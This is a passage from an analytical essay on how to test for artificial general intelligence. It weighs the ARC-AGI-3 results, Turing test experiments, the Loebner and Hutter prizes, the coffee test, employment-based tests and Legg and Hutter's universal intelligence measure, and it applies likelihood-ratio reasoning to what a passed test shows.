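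That is the only evidence Goertzel and Wigmore offer for the premise, and it comes from a single project. It also supports only part of the premise. If the components of an AGI are hard to build, a narrow program will be easy by comparison, but it doesn't follow that the narrow program will work better, or that there is one for every task. The argument's last step, from "any task" to "any test", is so short that the premise is almost the same as the conclusion. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on an assumption, and they say openly that they haven't proved anything.

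### A defence that any project could use

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive results along the way. They say that two thirds of an AGI, like two thirds of a human brain, may not be much use.

But a developer with a hopeless design could say the same thing. If good projects produce little until they are nearly finished, and bad projects never produce anything, an outsider can't use a lack of results to tell them apart. The outsider is left with their initial opinion, which should probably be low, since most attempts at AGI have failed.

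Good results can mislead too. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) repeats a joke by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus about a man who tries to get to the moon by climbing a tree and can report steady progress until he reaches the top.

Goertzel and Wigmore expected people to suspect that they were making excuses. They replied that they would love to have a rigorous measure, partly to convince sceptics and funders, and would celebrate if anybody found one. They were trying to explain why measurement had proved so difficult. There is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but it doesn't help a funder choose between two projects that have no results to show.

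The funder could ask the developers to test for synergy directly, before the system is finished. If two components are supposed to help each other, the developers can run each one alone, then both together, and compare the results. A gain wouldn't show that the design leads to AGI, but the lack of one would count against it.

Goertzel later defined such a gain more precisely. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2018) formally defines what it means for a mental process to be "stuck", and defines synergy as a relationship in which processes help each other when they get stuck. Goertzel proposes that synergy corresponds to an inequality between the effort required by different routes to a result. Roughly, translating the problem for another process, working on it there and translating the answer back takes less effort than continuing with the first process alone. He repeated the proposal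 in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021). The 2011 article had predicted that a future science of AGI would contain theorems about these matters, and Goertzel presented the 2018 model as a hopeful step towards them. But even a good theorem about how components help each other would leave open whether a narrow program could do better than a partial set of those components.

### Making a test harder to game

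The premise is that each task can be done by some narrow program, not that a single narrow program can do every task, so a test that combines many tasks might still exclude narrow programs. In an email discussion that Goertzel copied into the comments, Russell Wallace argued that a single test is of little use because a system can ace it and still be unable to do anything else. He proposed a compound test of many different tasks. Burnell and colleagues found in 2026 that existing tests still didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition.

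Goertzel objected that the ranking of systems would depend on how the tester weighted the tasks. He also thought that a developer could pass with a set of specialised programs, one for each task, and that an AGI would not beat such a set until it was rather advanced.

Adams and colleagues call this the "big switch statement" approach, after the programming instruction that checks which of several cases applies and runs the code for that case. They regard it as the obvious risk of any long list of tasks. They answer that many of their areas of competence involve learning and generalisation, so even a big switch would have to choose between programs that could learn a great deal. This is only a partial answer, because combining a program that can learn any video game with one that can learn any reading passage doesn't produce one that can learn to cook. Adams and colleagues also recommend broad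 families of tasks in settings that developers can't know beforehand, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one.

Whether a big switch would be cheating depends partly on the definition of AGI. With enough programs it could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but not Chollet's, since it would need a new program for each new kind of task.

People can also create a grab-bag by accident when they credit one system with the achievements of several. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) warns against doing this with GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that prompted the September claims. A stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Astra formalised and verified the proof.

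Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, later suggested assessing how well a system performs the main functions of human-like intelligence and whether it does so compactly. Measuring compactness would count against a grab-bag, because a thousand specialised programs would presumably take up more space than one program that can learn a thousand tasks. But the tester would have to look inside the system, which Rohrer wanted to avoid. He said that a benchmark should score systems only on what they can do.

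Richard Loosemore suggested considering how a robot had acquired its skills. If someone claimed that a robot could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, he would be interested only if the same robot had a history of learning skills up to and including that one. He admitted that this was a gut feeling and that he could do little to make the test more rigorous. Goertzel thought the approach sensible but open to gaming, because a developer could program in the finished skill and have the machine reveal it gradually, as if it were learning.

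A tester could make that trick harder by choosing the lessons. If the robot gets lessons in making soup and is then good at making coffee, its skill with coffee probably didn't come from the lessons.

Measuring progress is much easier for people who already accept a theory of intelligence. Goertzel conceded this in the comments, adding that the measurement would make sense only to the extent that they were confident in the theory. The 2015 paper with the joke about the tree is an example. It treats general intelligence as mostly data compression, which means finding short programs that reproduce the data. A developer starts with a provably general algorithm and measures the level of complexity up to which it can solve every compression problem. Nobody has to worry about gaming, because a proof, rather than the scores, establishes that the algorithm is general. But a researcher who doesn't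 think intelligence is mostly compression has no reason to accept the result.

Goertzel thought the most promising approach for people who don't share a theory was to give the systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. A developer can't assemble a grab-bag of narrow programs for the tasks without knowing what they will be. An anonymous commenter replied that no problem is completely new, since every problem belongs to some abstract category. That seems right, so secrecy only partly prevents developers from preparing. A developer who knows only that the puzzles will all be coloured grids can still prepare for coloured grids.

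### The jump that Goertzel predicted

Goertzel also predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly on a test of this kind until they reached "a certain critical level of internal completeness". Their capabilities would then jump, in what he called the "AGI Sputnik Moment", and steady progress would follow. In the toy model, the last three components raise the score from 8% to 100%.

The closest thing to his test so far is probably ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions and no stated goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score rose from 0.51% at the launch in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes as a "step-function change". By November, the leading models from OpenAI, Google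 and Anthropic had reached 97% or more. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists five less powerful models from that autumn that scored below 6%, although they had scored between 57% and 82% on the previous version.

Part of the jump came from the harness, the software around a model that controls its memory, tools and interaction with the task. Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that carried forward only the notes the model wrote, and 99.9% in one that also preserved its reasoning between requests. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games with existing, unmodified models. Their harness had the models write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan.

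This result is weak evidence for cognitive synergy in particular, because almost anyone would expect a system that loses its reasoning between moves to do badly at a long game. A believer in synergy could still find it encouraging that adding something to unchanged models raised their scores enormously.

The jump may also come from the games. ARC Prize noticed an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. If a model either understands a game or doesn't, a gradual improvement in ability can produce a sudden rise in scores.

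Goertzel expected the jump to come when a system was complete enough, but there is much less evidence for that part of his prediction. The AGI Society also lists Astra's scores on other tests, including 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. These are hard to interpret without human scores, but they don't look like the scores of a system that has just acquired its last missing component. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that Astra is an AGI. ARC-AGI-3 can't show the steady progress that should follow the jump, because the best scores are already at the maximum.

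The ARC tests also provide some evidence on whether narrow programs always win. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, describes training a small model from scratch on the puzzles of the first version, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model beat many large language models, as Goertzel and Wigmore would have expected. But the best general models now score 98.5% on those puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, the winning entry in a 2026 contest for systems that can run offline scored 72.56%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, while the general model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special harness.

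The contest is not a fair comparison, because entrants couldn't use the largest models over the internet. Still, we can no longer safely assume that a purpose-built system will do better. Goertzel and Wigmore's premise concerns only partial systems, so it could still hold if today's best models are already AGIs. But it is hard to defend if the models are only partway there, unless people could write much better narrow programs than those that exist now.

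### What a pass can support

Roitblat raises a more basic objection, which applies to final tests as well. People who take a pass as proof of general intelligence are reasoning like this:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. This system passed the test.
3. Therefore, it has general intelligence.

Inferring general intelligence from a passed test is a mistake that logicians call affirming the consequent, because something else could have produced the pass. As Roitblat puts it, we can't tell from missing cookies who took them, and someone who passes a test may have known only the answer key. A system can pass by a general method that would also work on other problems, or by one that works only on the test.

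Roitblat's example is a set of visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what feature all the drawings in the first group have and those in the second lack. A developer named Kharagorgiev wrote a program that did a passable job on a simplified version, where it only had to choose which of two pictures belonged with the first group. He had trained its neural network on a million images made from 24 basic kinds of shape. Roitblat objects that most of the intelligence in this system was Kharagorgiev's, because he had turned an open-ended problem into a choice from a fixed list.

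Roitblat then goes too far in saying that benchmarks are of no value for inferring that general intelligence caused a correct answer, because an argument can fail as a proof and still provide good evidence. If cookies disappear while four children are at home, that is weak evidence against any one of them, but if only one child is at home, it is nearly conclusive.

So the tester needs to know how many other explanations there are for a pass, and how likely they are. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of a pass if the system is general, divided by the probability of a pass if it is narrow. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass:

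odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | general) / P(pass | narrow).

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is general, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that 90% of general systems and 30% of narrow systems would pass the test. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a pass raises the odds to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%, and the system is still probably narrow. If only 1% of narrow systems would pass, the ratio is 90, and a pass raises the odds to 90 to 9, or a probability of about 91%.

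| Narrow systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "general" after a pass | Probability of "general" after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 3 | 25% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90 | 91% | 1.1% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a test designer should focus on showing that narrow systems rarely pass. That would raise the tester's 25% far more than proving that any AGI would pass. Such a proof would raise the pass rate for general systems from 90% to 100%, but would raise the tester's 25% only to 27%.

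The same arithmetic shows that, if Goertzel and Wigmore are right, passing the test can be evidence against a system being a half-built AGI. Suppose the tester again starts at 10%, half-built AGIs pass 5% of the time, and narrow systems pass 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the probability that the system is a half-built AGI from 10% to about 2%, and a fail raises it to 13%.

The pass rate for narrow systems is hard to estimate, partly because it depends on which narrow systems the tester considers. Almost no existing program would pass the rulebook test by accident, but a program written to win unfamiliar board games might have a good chance. The right comparison is with narrow systems whose builders knew as much about the test, and had as much reason to prepare for it, as the builders of the system that passed.

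A small change to a test can sometimes make a narrow system less likely to pass. Roitblat describes a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement. A better solution is to notice that the missing corners are the same colour and that each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Both methods give the right answer on an ordinary board, but on a much larger one, trying every arrangement would take far too long, while the argument about colours still works immediately. A tester who uses the larger board and sets a time limit therefore learns more from a pass, at least if the solution isn't in the system's training data.

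Evidence about how a system reached its answers can also help. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 used a compact notation the model had developed to track rules and plans in unfamiliar games. A system that had only memorised answers seems unlikely to produce such notes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had long argued that AI needs explicit models of the world, was pleased to see them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also complains that scientists know little about how the system works, and says the key question is how robust this ability is.

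The pass rate for narrow systems can also change quickly as people work on a test. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2025 ARC Prize contest scored 24.03% on the second version of the puzzles. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% mark required for the grand prize. A tester judging by the 2025 contest would have thought a purpose-built system had almost no chance of passing.

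## Prizes and everyday tasks as tests

The Turing test shows what happens to a test when many people spend decades trying to beat it. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with one that an experiment could answer.

Turing began with a game played by three people. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual version today, the interrogator chats with a person and a machine and has to pick out the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't do this reliably.

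Turing thought a pass would be evidence of thinking, since the interrogator can ask about almost anything, from chess to poetry. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later argued that nothing could win the game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. If he was right, hardly any narrow system would pass, so a pass would have a very high likelihood ratio.

Laird and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the Turing test had failed as a scientific tool. They called it informal and imprecise, and said that Turing had not designed it for easy replication and that it covers only some of the characteristics people associate with intelligence. It also has no intermediate stages to guide a developer whose program fails. None of the major projects pursuing human-level intelligence at the time used it to evaluate their systems.

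### The Loebner Prize

The people who did use the Turing test were mostly entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019. The most humanlike program usually won a few thousand dollars. Hugh Loebner, the sponsor, also offered $25,000 and $100,000 for programs that could pass stricter versions of the test, but nobody won either prize.

In the first contest, each program had to keep to one topic. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes how Joseph Weintraub won $1,500 with a program whose topic was whimsical conversation. Five judges ranked the program as human. The topic was shrewd because a whimsical speaker can change the subject whenever a question is too hard. Weintraub also won three of the next four contests.

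The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, but entrants kept relying on evasion. When one AI researcher told a program that his daughter's name was Allegra and then asked it for her name, the program asked whether she was a big part of his problem.

Laird and colleagues noted that none of the major competitors seemed to be pursuing human-level intelligence. Andrew Ng (2026) recalls in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that a program needed to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed intelligence. In the comments on his 2011 article with Wigmore, Goertzel argued that people made moderate progress on the Loebner Prize by gaming it, that dramatic progress was really hard, and that progress in between might not be feasible. If he was right, the contest was nearly useless as a test of partial progress, because scores could rise for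 years without anyone getting closer to a real pass.

### People who fail the test

Cynthia Clay took part in the 1991 contest as one of the humans, answering questions about Shakespeare. Three judges mistook her for a computer. At least one of them thought that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Judges at Bletchley Park made similar mistakes in 2012, and *Human misidentification in Turing tests* presents some of the transcripts.

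These mistakes are useful to a tester because they show how often the test fails people, the only systems that everyone agrees have general intelligence. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) gives figures from a large online game in which players chatted briefly with a person or a chatbot and then decided which it was. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a bot. They therefore judged 73% of the people and 40% of the bots to be human, so the likelihood ratio of a "human" verdict is 0.73 / 0.40, or about 1.8. If a partner is equally likely to be either, one such verdict raises the probability that it is a person from 50% to only 65%.

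A low pass mark makes the problem worse. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling a machine from a person after five minutes of questioning. In 2014, a contest organiser said that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed because 33% of the judges thought it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave the judges an excuse for its poor grammar and ignorance. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) object in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that the organisers misread Turing's 70% prediction as a pass mark.

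### Controlled experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a much more careful version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Everyone played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness, which produced 1,023 games.

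Jones and Bergen tested the language models GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two prompts. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In the persona prompt, they also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the short prompt. Later they ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

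The percentages below show how often the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Prompt | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Short | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | Short | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | None | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | Short | 21% | – |

ELIZA's low scores show that the interrogators weren't simply guessing, which would have given every machine, including ELIZA, a score of about 50%. By the usual standard, all three models therefore passed with the persona prompt. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than not.

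It is much less clear that the test measured intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same underlying abilities with either prompt, but the persona doubled its score. With the short prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. A good measure of general intelligence should separate a modern language model from a 1960s chatbot even when the model has not been told to use slang.

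Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs instructions, and that ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote. They add that tricks can't be the whole explanation, since a model has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. This reasonably defends the claim that the models can imitate people in conversation, which takes considerable ability. But it doesn't explain why a measure of intelligence should depend so heavily on the persona, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure humanlikeness.

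The interrogators' behaviour supports that reading. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because its replies were sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs of a human. Turing could assume that interrogators would identify a machine by what it couldn't do, but they can also identify a modern model because it shows too much knowledge. The same thing counted against Cynthia Clay in 1991.

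### Why the experiments disagree

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. They followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could, set no time limit, and also ran his original game, in which a man imitates a woman. The interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman (43%), which is not significantly different from guessing.

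Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why other models passed. But in their own data, game length had no significant effect on accuracy, and their median game against the machine took 12 minutes, less than the 15 minutes that GPT-5 and LLaMa survived.

The model and the prompt seem more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and its prompt asked for formal language in answers of up to two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each mattered.

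Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, reduced the influence of the researcher's prompt by giving ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human participants and having it write its own instructions. They added only that each answer should be about as long as the human's. The game was in Finnish, and they predicted the model would fail, partly because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language and there is less Finnish text to train on.

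It passed: the judges made 17 correct and 16 incorrect final choices, and another three were too unsure to count either way. With only 36 games, judges who would be right 60% of the time in the long run could easily produce this result. Still, the judges did much worse than the interrogators who faced GPT-4-Turbo, even though the judges' games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

Judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, often because they assumed that colloquial Finnish came from a human. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world. A model that passes in one setting may fail in another. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

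A pass could mean that the machine writes just as people do, or that the judges miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and GPT models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding. They showed judges one human and one machine answer, one after the other, and asked which was which. The judges were more than 3,800 people and the models themselves.

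The researchers also trained a simple statistical model to identify the source of each answer from features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. It was right 98% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% of the time for GPT-5's, so GPT-5's answers were somewhat more like a person's but still usually distinguishable.

People often failed to spot the machine answers. Zhao and colleagues measured how well judges could tell machine answers from human ones using a statistic called d′ ("d prime"), which is zero for a judge who can't tell them apart at all. When the machine answers came from GPT-5, people scored 0.77 at finding the machine's answer and 0.27 at finding the human's. GPT-5 itself, as a judge, scored 2.09 and 2.01 on these two tasks.

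These were written answers rather than live chats, so the figures don't measure how well GPT-5 would do as an interrogator in the full game. But they show that people can misjudge the source of a text even when it contains enough information to identify that source. The same machine could pass this year and fail next year if the judges learned what to look for.

### Compressing text

The Hutter Prize pays people who store a fixed sample of Wikipedia in less space than the previous record, so it doesn't rely on judges who could be fooled. The program has to reproduce the text exactly, and its own size counts towards the total.

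The prize is named after Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical definition of intelligence with Shane Legg. Adams and colleagues summarise the definition as a system's average success at earning rewards across all possible environments, with more weight on those that a short program can describe. They find the underlying idea of intelligence as compression useful, but object that it leaves out what makes intelligence human-level, since people are especially good at the kinds of environment in which they develop.

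Compression is related to intelligence through prediction. If a program gives the next character of a text a probability *p*, it can store that character in about −log₂ *p* bits. The length of the whole compressed text is then roughly

L = −Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the character in position *i* and the probability depends on everything before it. Good predictions therefore make short files. Suppose a text states that Anne is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Clare, and then names the tallest. A program that only knows the answer is one of the three needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for the first letter. A program that can follow the reasoning might give "A" a probability of 0.9 and need only 0.15 bits.

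A reader named Josh Jordan asked Goertzel why the compression prize wasn't a measure of progress that nobody could game. Goertzel agreed that a humanlike mind connected to a text compressor would probably do really well. But he thought the easiest way to make a small gain was to tweak the statistics of existing compressors, which wouldn't bring anyone much closer to AGI. He also didn't see how the prize could evaluate systems between a slightly better compressor and a humanlike mind.

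Some invented numbers show why the objection is plausible. Suppose a good compressor stores a text of a million characters in a million bits. If one character in every thousand depends on reasoning like the example about height, perfect reasoning saves about 1.43 bits on each of them, or 1,430 bits in total. A statistical tweak that shortens the whole file by 1% saves 10,000 bits, about seven times as much, without any improvement in reasoning. Understanding matters more once people have used up the easy savings, but nobody can tell from file size alone when that has happened.

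Part of Goertzel's argument looks weaker than it did in 2011. Developers train language models to predict text by minimising essentially the same sum that compressors minimise, and better prediction has produced models far more general than the compressors of that time.

Even so, the prize isn't a good test, because it excludes many of the systems that best support the idea behind it. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for example, has 405 billion adjustable numbers and takes up hundreds of times more space than the billion characters in the sample, so it is too large to qualify.

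A tester could drop the size limit and compare how well language models compress text they have never seen. If the better compressors also scored higher on other tests, that would be convergent evidence, but it would be hard to interpret because bigger models might be better at everything, including things that have little to do with general intelligence. File size still wouldn't measure abilities that barely involve text, such as finding the milk in somebody else's fridge.

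### Making coffee in a stranger's house

In 2007, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this task into a test, which they considered demanding enough to be an equivalent of the Turing test for robots.

The robot starts outside a typical home. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder and wait for an invitation to enter. Then it has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

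Adams and colleagues break some of this down into smaller tasks. The robot should follow a gesture towards the kitchen, avoid bumping into pets, and cope sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door or nobody is home. It should also work out that a drip pot is usable without its top but a percolator is not. A tester could score these tasks separately to measure partial progress, although each would be easier to program for alone than as part of the whole job.

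They argue that cheating would be extremely difficult. Even if the robot had a database of every coffee maker on the market, programming the movements for each case would cost far too much because kitchens and containers vary so much. The only reasonably economical approach, they say, is to build a robot that can learn to make coffee and do any similar household chore. They compare it to a ten-year-old, who could make coffee in most homes after a week of practice in a variety of them.

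Goertzel co-wrote that paper, yet he and Wigmore had reported a year earlier that some researchers thought a narrow program could probably game the coffee test. The version they described was easier, since the robot only had to go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee.

The argument about cost may well rule out programming every movement by hand, but it doesn't rule out training. A rich company could record people making coffee in thousands of homes and train a robot on the recordings. The robot would have learned its skill and might cope with almost any kitchen, but it wouldn't follow that it could learn to fold laundry. The company might be able to train another robot to do that in the same way, which would make the training method general but leave each robot narrow.

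After the robot has served the coffee, a tester could check for this by having the householder show it once how to make a sandwich or load the dishwasher, and seeing whether it learns about as quickly as a child would. If Adams and colleagues are right, most robots that pass the coffee test should do well on this one too. If many fail, passing the coffee test is mainly evidence of skill at making coffee.

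### Going to university

The robot college student test is attractive because universities already have courses, examiners and pass marks, which nobody chose to suit a particular AI project.

Adams and colleagues describe a similar test that takes place in a secondary school. A machine joins a real class as a figure on a big screen and receives the textbooks in electronic form. Hidden staff may translate speech and gestures into a form it can use, so that it doesn't need to see or hear well. The testers look at its marks, how it approaches problems, and how it gets on with the teacher and the other students. They might also measure whether the class learns more or less with the machine in it.

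Passing a set of exam papers is a much weaker achievement than this. An exam covers what a course has taught and leaves out what practically every student can already do, such as remembering last week's conversation or noticing that a lecture has moved to another room. A degree is still decent evidence that a person has these abilities, since someone without them would struggle to get one. But a machine might answer the papers very well and lack them entirely, just as the old analogy programs had no other useful skills. Attending the whole course would test some of these abilities.

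A good result in a chemistry exam suggests that a student learned chemistry on the course, but a language model may have learned it all before the course began. In that case, the result shows almost nothing about the model's ability to learn from teaching. One of the tasks in Adams and colleagues is a better test of that ability. The machine starts with a few basic concepts and has to work through a textbook from simple problems to advanced ones, using the techniques that the book explains.

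If a model has already been trained on most textbooks, the examiners would have to write a new one. They might invent a language with its own grammar and teach it to the model and a group of students for a term. They would test everyone at the start and the end, and the difference in scores would show how much each had learned.

### Doing people's jobs

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, suggested using paid work as the standard. He claimed that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. Adams and colleagues adopted this as the practical goal of their roadmap, and they treat making coffee as one special case of it.

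Nilsson's claim makes the automation of most paid tasks a necessary condition for human-level AI, but not a sufficient one. Thousands of special-purpose programs might do most of the world's paid work without any of them being general. Nilsson was aware of this and argued against working towards the goal that way. He wanted a single system with a modest set of built-in abilities that could learn any of thousands of jobs. A test based on his view should therefore record how much teaching the system needs for each new job, as well as how well it eventually does the job.

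The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by number of tasks, hours or wages. In an economy with 1,000 kinds of paid task, a machine that can do 600 of them can do most tasks. If those 600 take up only 30% of working hours, though, it can do less than a third of the work. If they are the best-paid tasks, they might account for well over half of all wages. A tester has to choose a measure before the results come in, because otherwise a company can choose the one that gives it the best result.

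The list of tasks also changes as machines improve. When a machine can do something cheaply, employers tend to stop paying people to do it, and the task drops off the list. If testers always used the current list, a machine could take over one occupation after another while its score hardly moved. They could avoid this by fixing the list at a date such as 2005, when Nilsson made his proposal. The score would then measure progress on that year's work, though it would gradually become less relevant to the work people do.

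### Ng's Turing-AGI test

Ng's proposal, published in January 2026, combines paid work with Turing's idea of a judge who can ask for anything. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, has a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The candidate might train as a call centre operator, for example, and then take calls while getting feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

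Ng wants to measure the ability to do useful work instead of the ability to fool people. He argues that a fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence, and that developers tune their models to it, at least indirectly. He also thinks that businesses set a low bar for AGI so that they can announce it is near, which misleads students choosing what to study and executives deciding what to fund. If every system failed in a public competition, he would welcome that because it would reduce the hype.

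The test has several advantages over Turing's. The machine doesn't have to hide its knowledge or make typing errors, and the training period lets the judge see it learn. A tester could also compare its work with that of several professionals, which would be wise because any one of them might perform unusually badly. However, the test can't cover physical jobs, so a machine could pass without being able to do simple physical tasks such as making coffee.

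Even a surprise job is not enough to establish generality if it is the only one. Suppose one system can do 80% of the jobs that judges might choose, and another can do 99%. Both would probably pass a test of one job chosen at random, so a pass does little to distinguish them. With ten jobs, their chances of passing all of them are 0.8¹⁰ and 0.99¹⁰, or about 11% and 90%. With twenty, they are about 1% and 82%. If each job takes three days, twenty jobs mean 60 days of work for every candidate, including the humans. Ng's article makes the case for the test but reports no results from it and doesn't specify how many jobs a machine would have to do.

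The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Analysis done | Main result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Controlled experiments in English and Finnish | Several language models pass, at least with a suitable prompt | How models would do against expert or trained judges |
| Loebner Prize | Contest records and criticism from AGI researchers | Programs won the small prizes largely through tricks, and nobody won the large ones | No way to tell real partial progress from better tricks |
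| Hutter Prize | Goertzel's informal argument | Small gains probably need no progress towards AGI | How much compression, if any, would require general intelligence |
| Coffee test | An argument from cost by Adams and colleagues, and a report of disagreement by Goertzel and Wigmore | Researchers disagree about whether a narrow system could pass | Whether a robot that passes can quickly learn other chores |
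| Robot college student | Informal arguments about what a degree requires | Completing a degree is stronger evidence than passing exam papers | How to separate what a machine learned on the course from what it already knew |
| Employment test | Nilsson's argument about paid tasks | Automating most paid tasks is plausibly necessary for human-level AI, but not sufficient | Which tasks to count, and how to weight them |
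| Turing-AGI test | Ng's argument for unannounced work | Measures useful work and learning, but only on a computer | How many jobs and human comparisons a pass should require |

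## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

The judge in Ng's test has to invent several days of work for every candidate. In the email discussion that followed Goertzel and Wigmore's article, Tim Tyler proposed using many tests and having a computer generate them. He pointed to a talk in which Shane Legg reported doing this.

Drawing tasks at random from a large collection lets a tester estimate how a system would do on the whole collection and work out the likely error. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. If a designer picks the tasks by hand, the result applies only to those tasks. Random selection also makes it harder for developers to prepare, because nobody knows which tasks will come up. But somebody still has to decide what goes into the collection and how often each kind of task should appear.

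### Every environment a computer could run

Legg and Marcus Hutter had already given about the most ambitious answer possible. In *Universal Intelligence*, published in 2007, they put every environment that a computer could simulate into the collection. Their measure of intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

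The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. If the shortest program for an environment has 10 bits, its weight is 1/1,024. At 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million, so 1,024 such environments count as much as a single 10-bit one. Legg and Hutter wanted the weights to reflect Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. An agent that tries simple explanations first should do well in simple environments, which make up most of the score.

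This measure handles narrow programs well, since Deep Blue would earn rewards in very few environments and score close to zero. It also does well on several of Rohrer's criteria. It is as broad as a test could be, gives a number, and applies to a thermostat as well as to a machine far beyond human level.

Nobody can calculate it. To find K(μ), a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those programs run for a very long time without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will eventually finish. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

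### An approximation, and what happened when people used it

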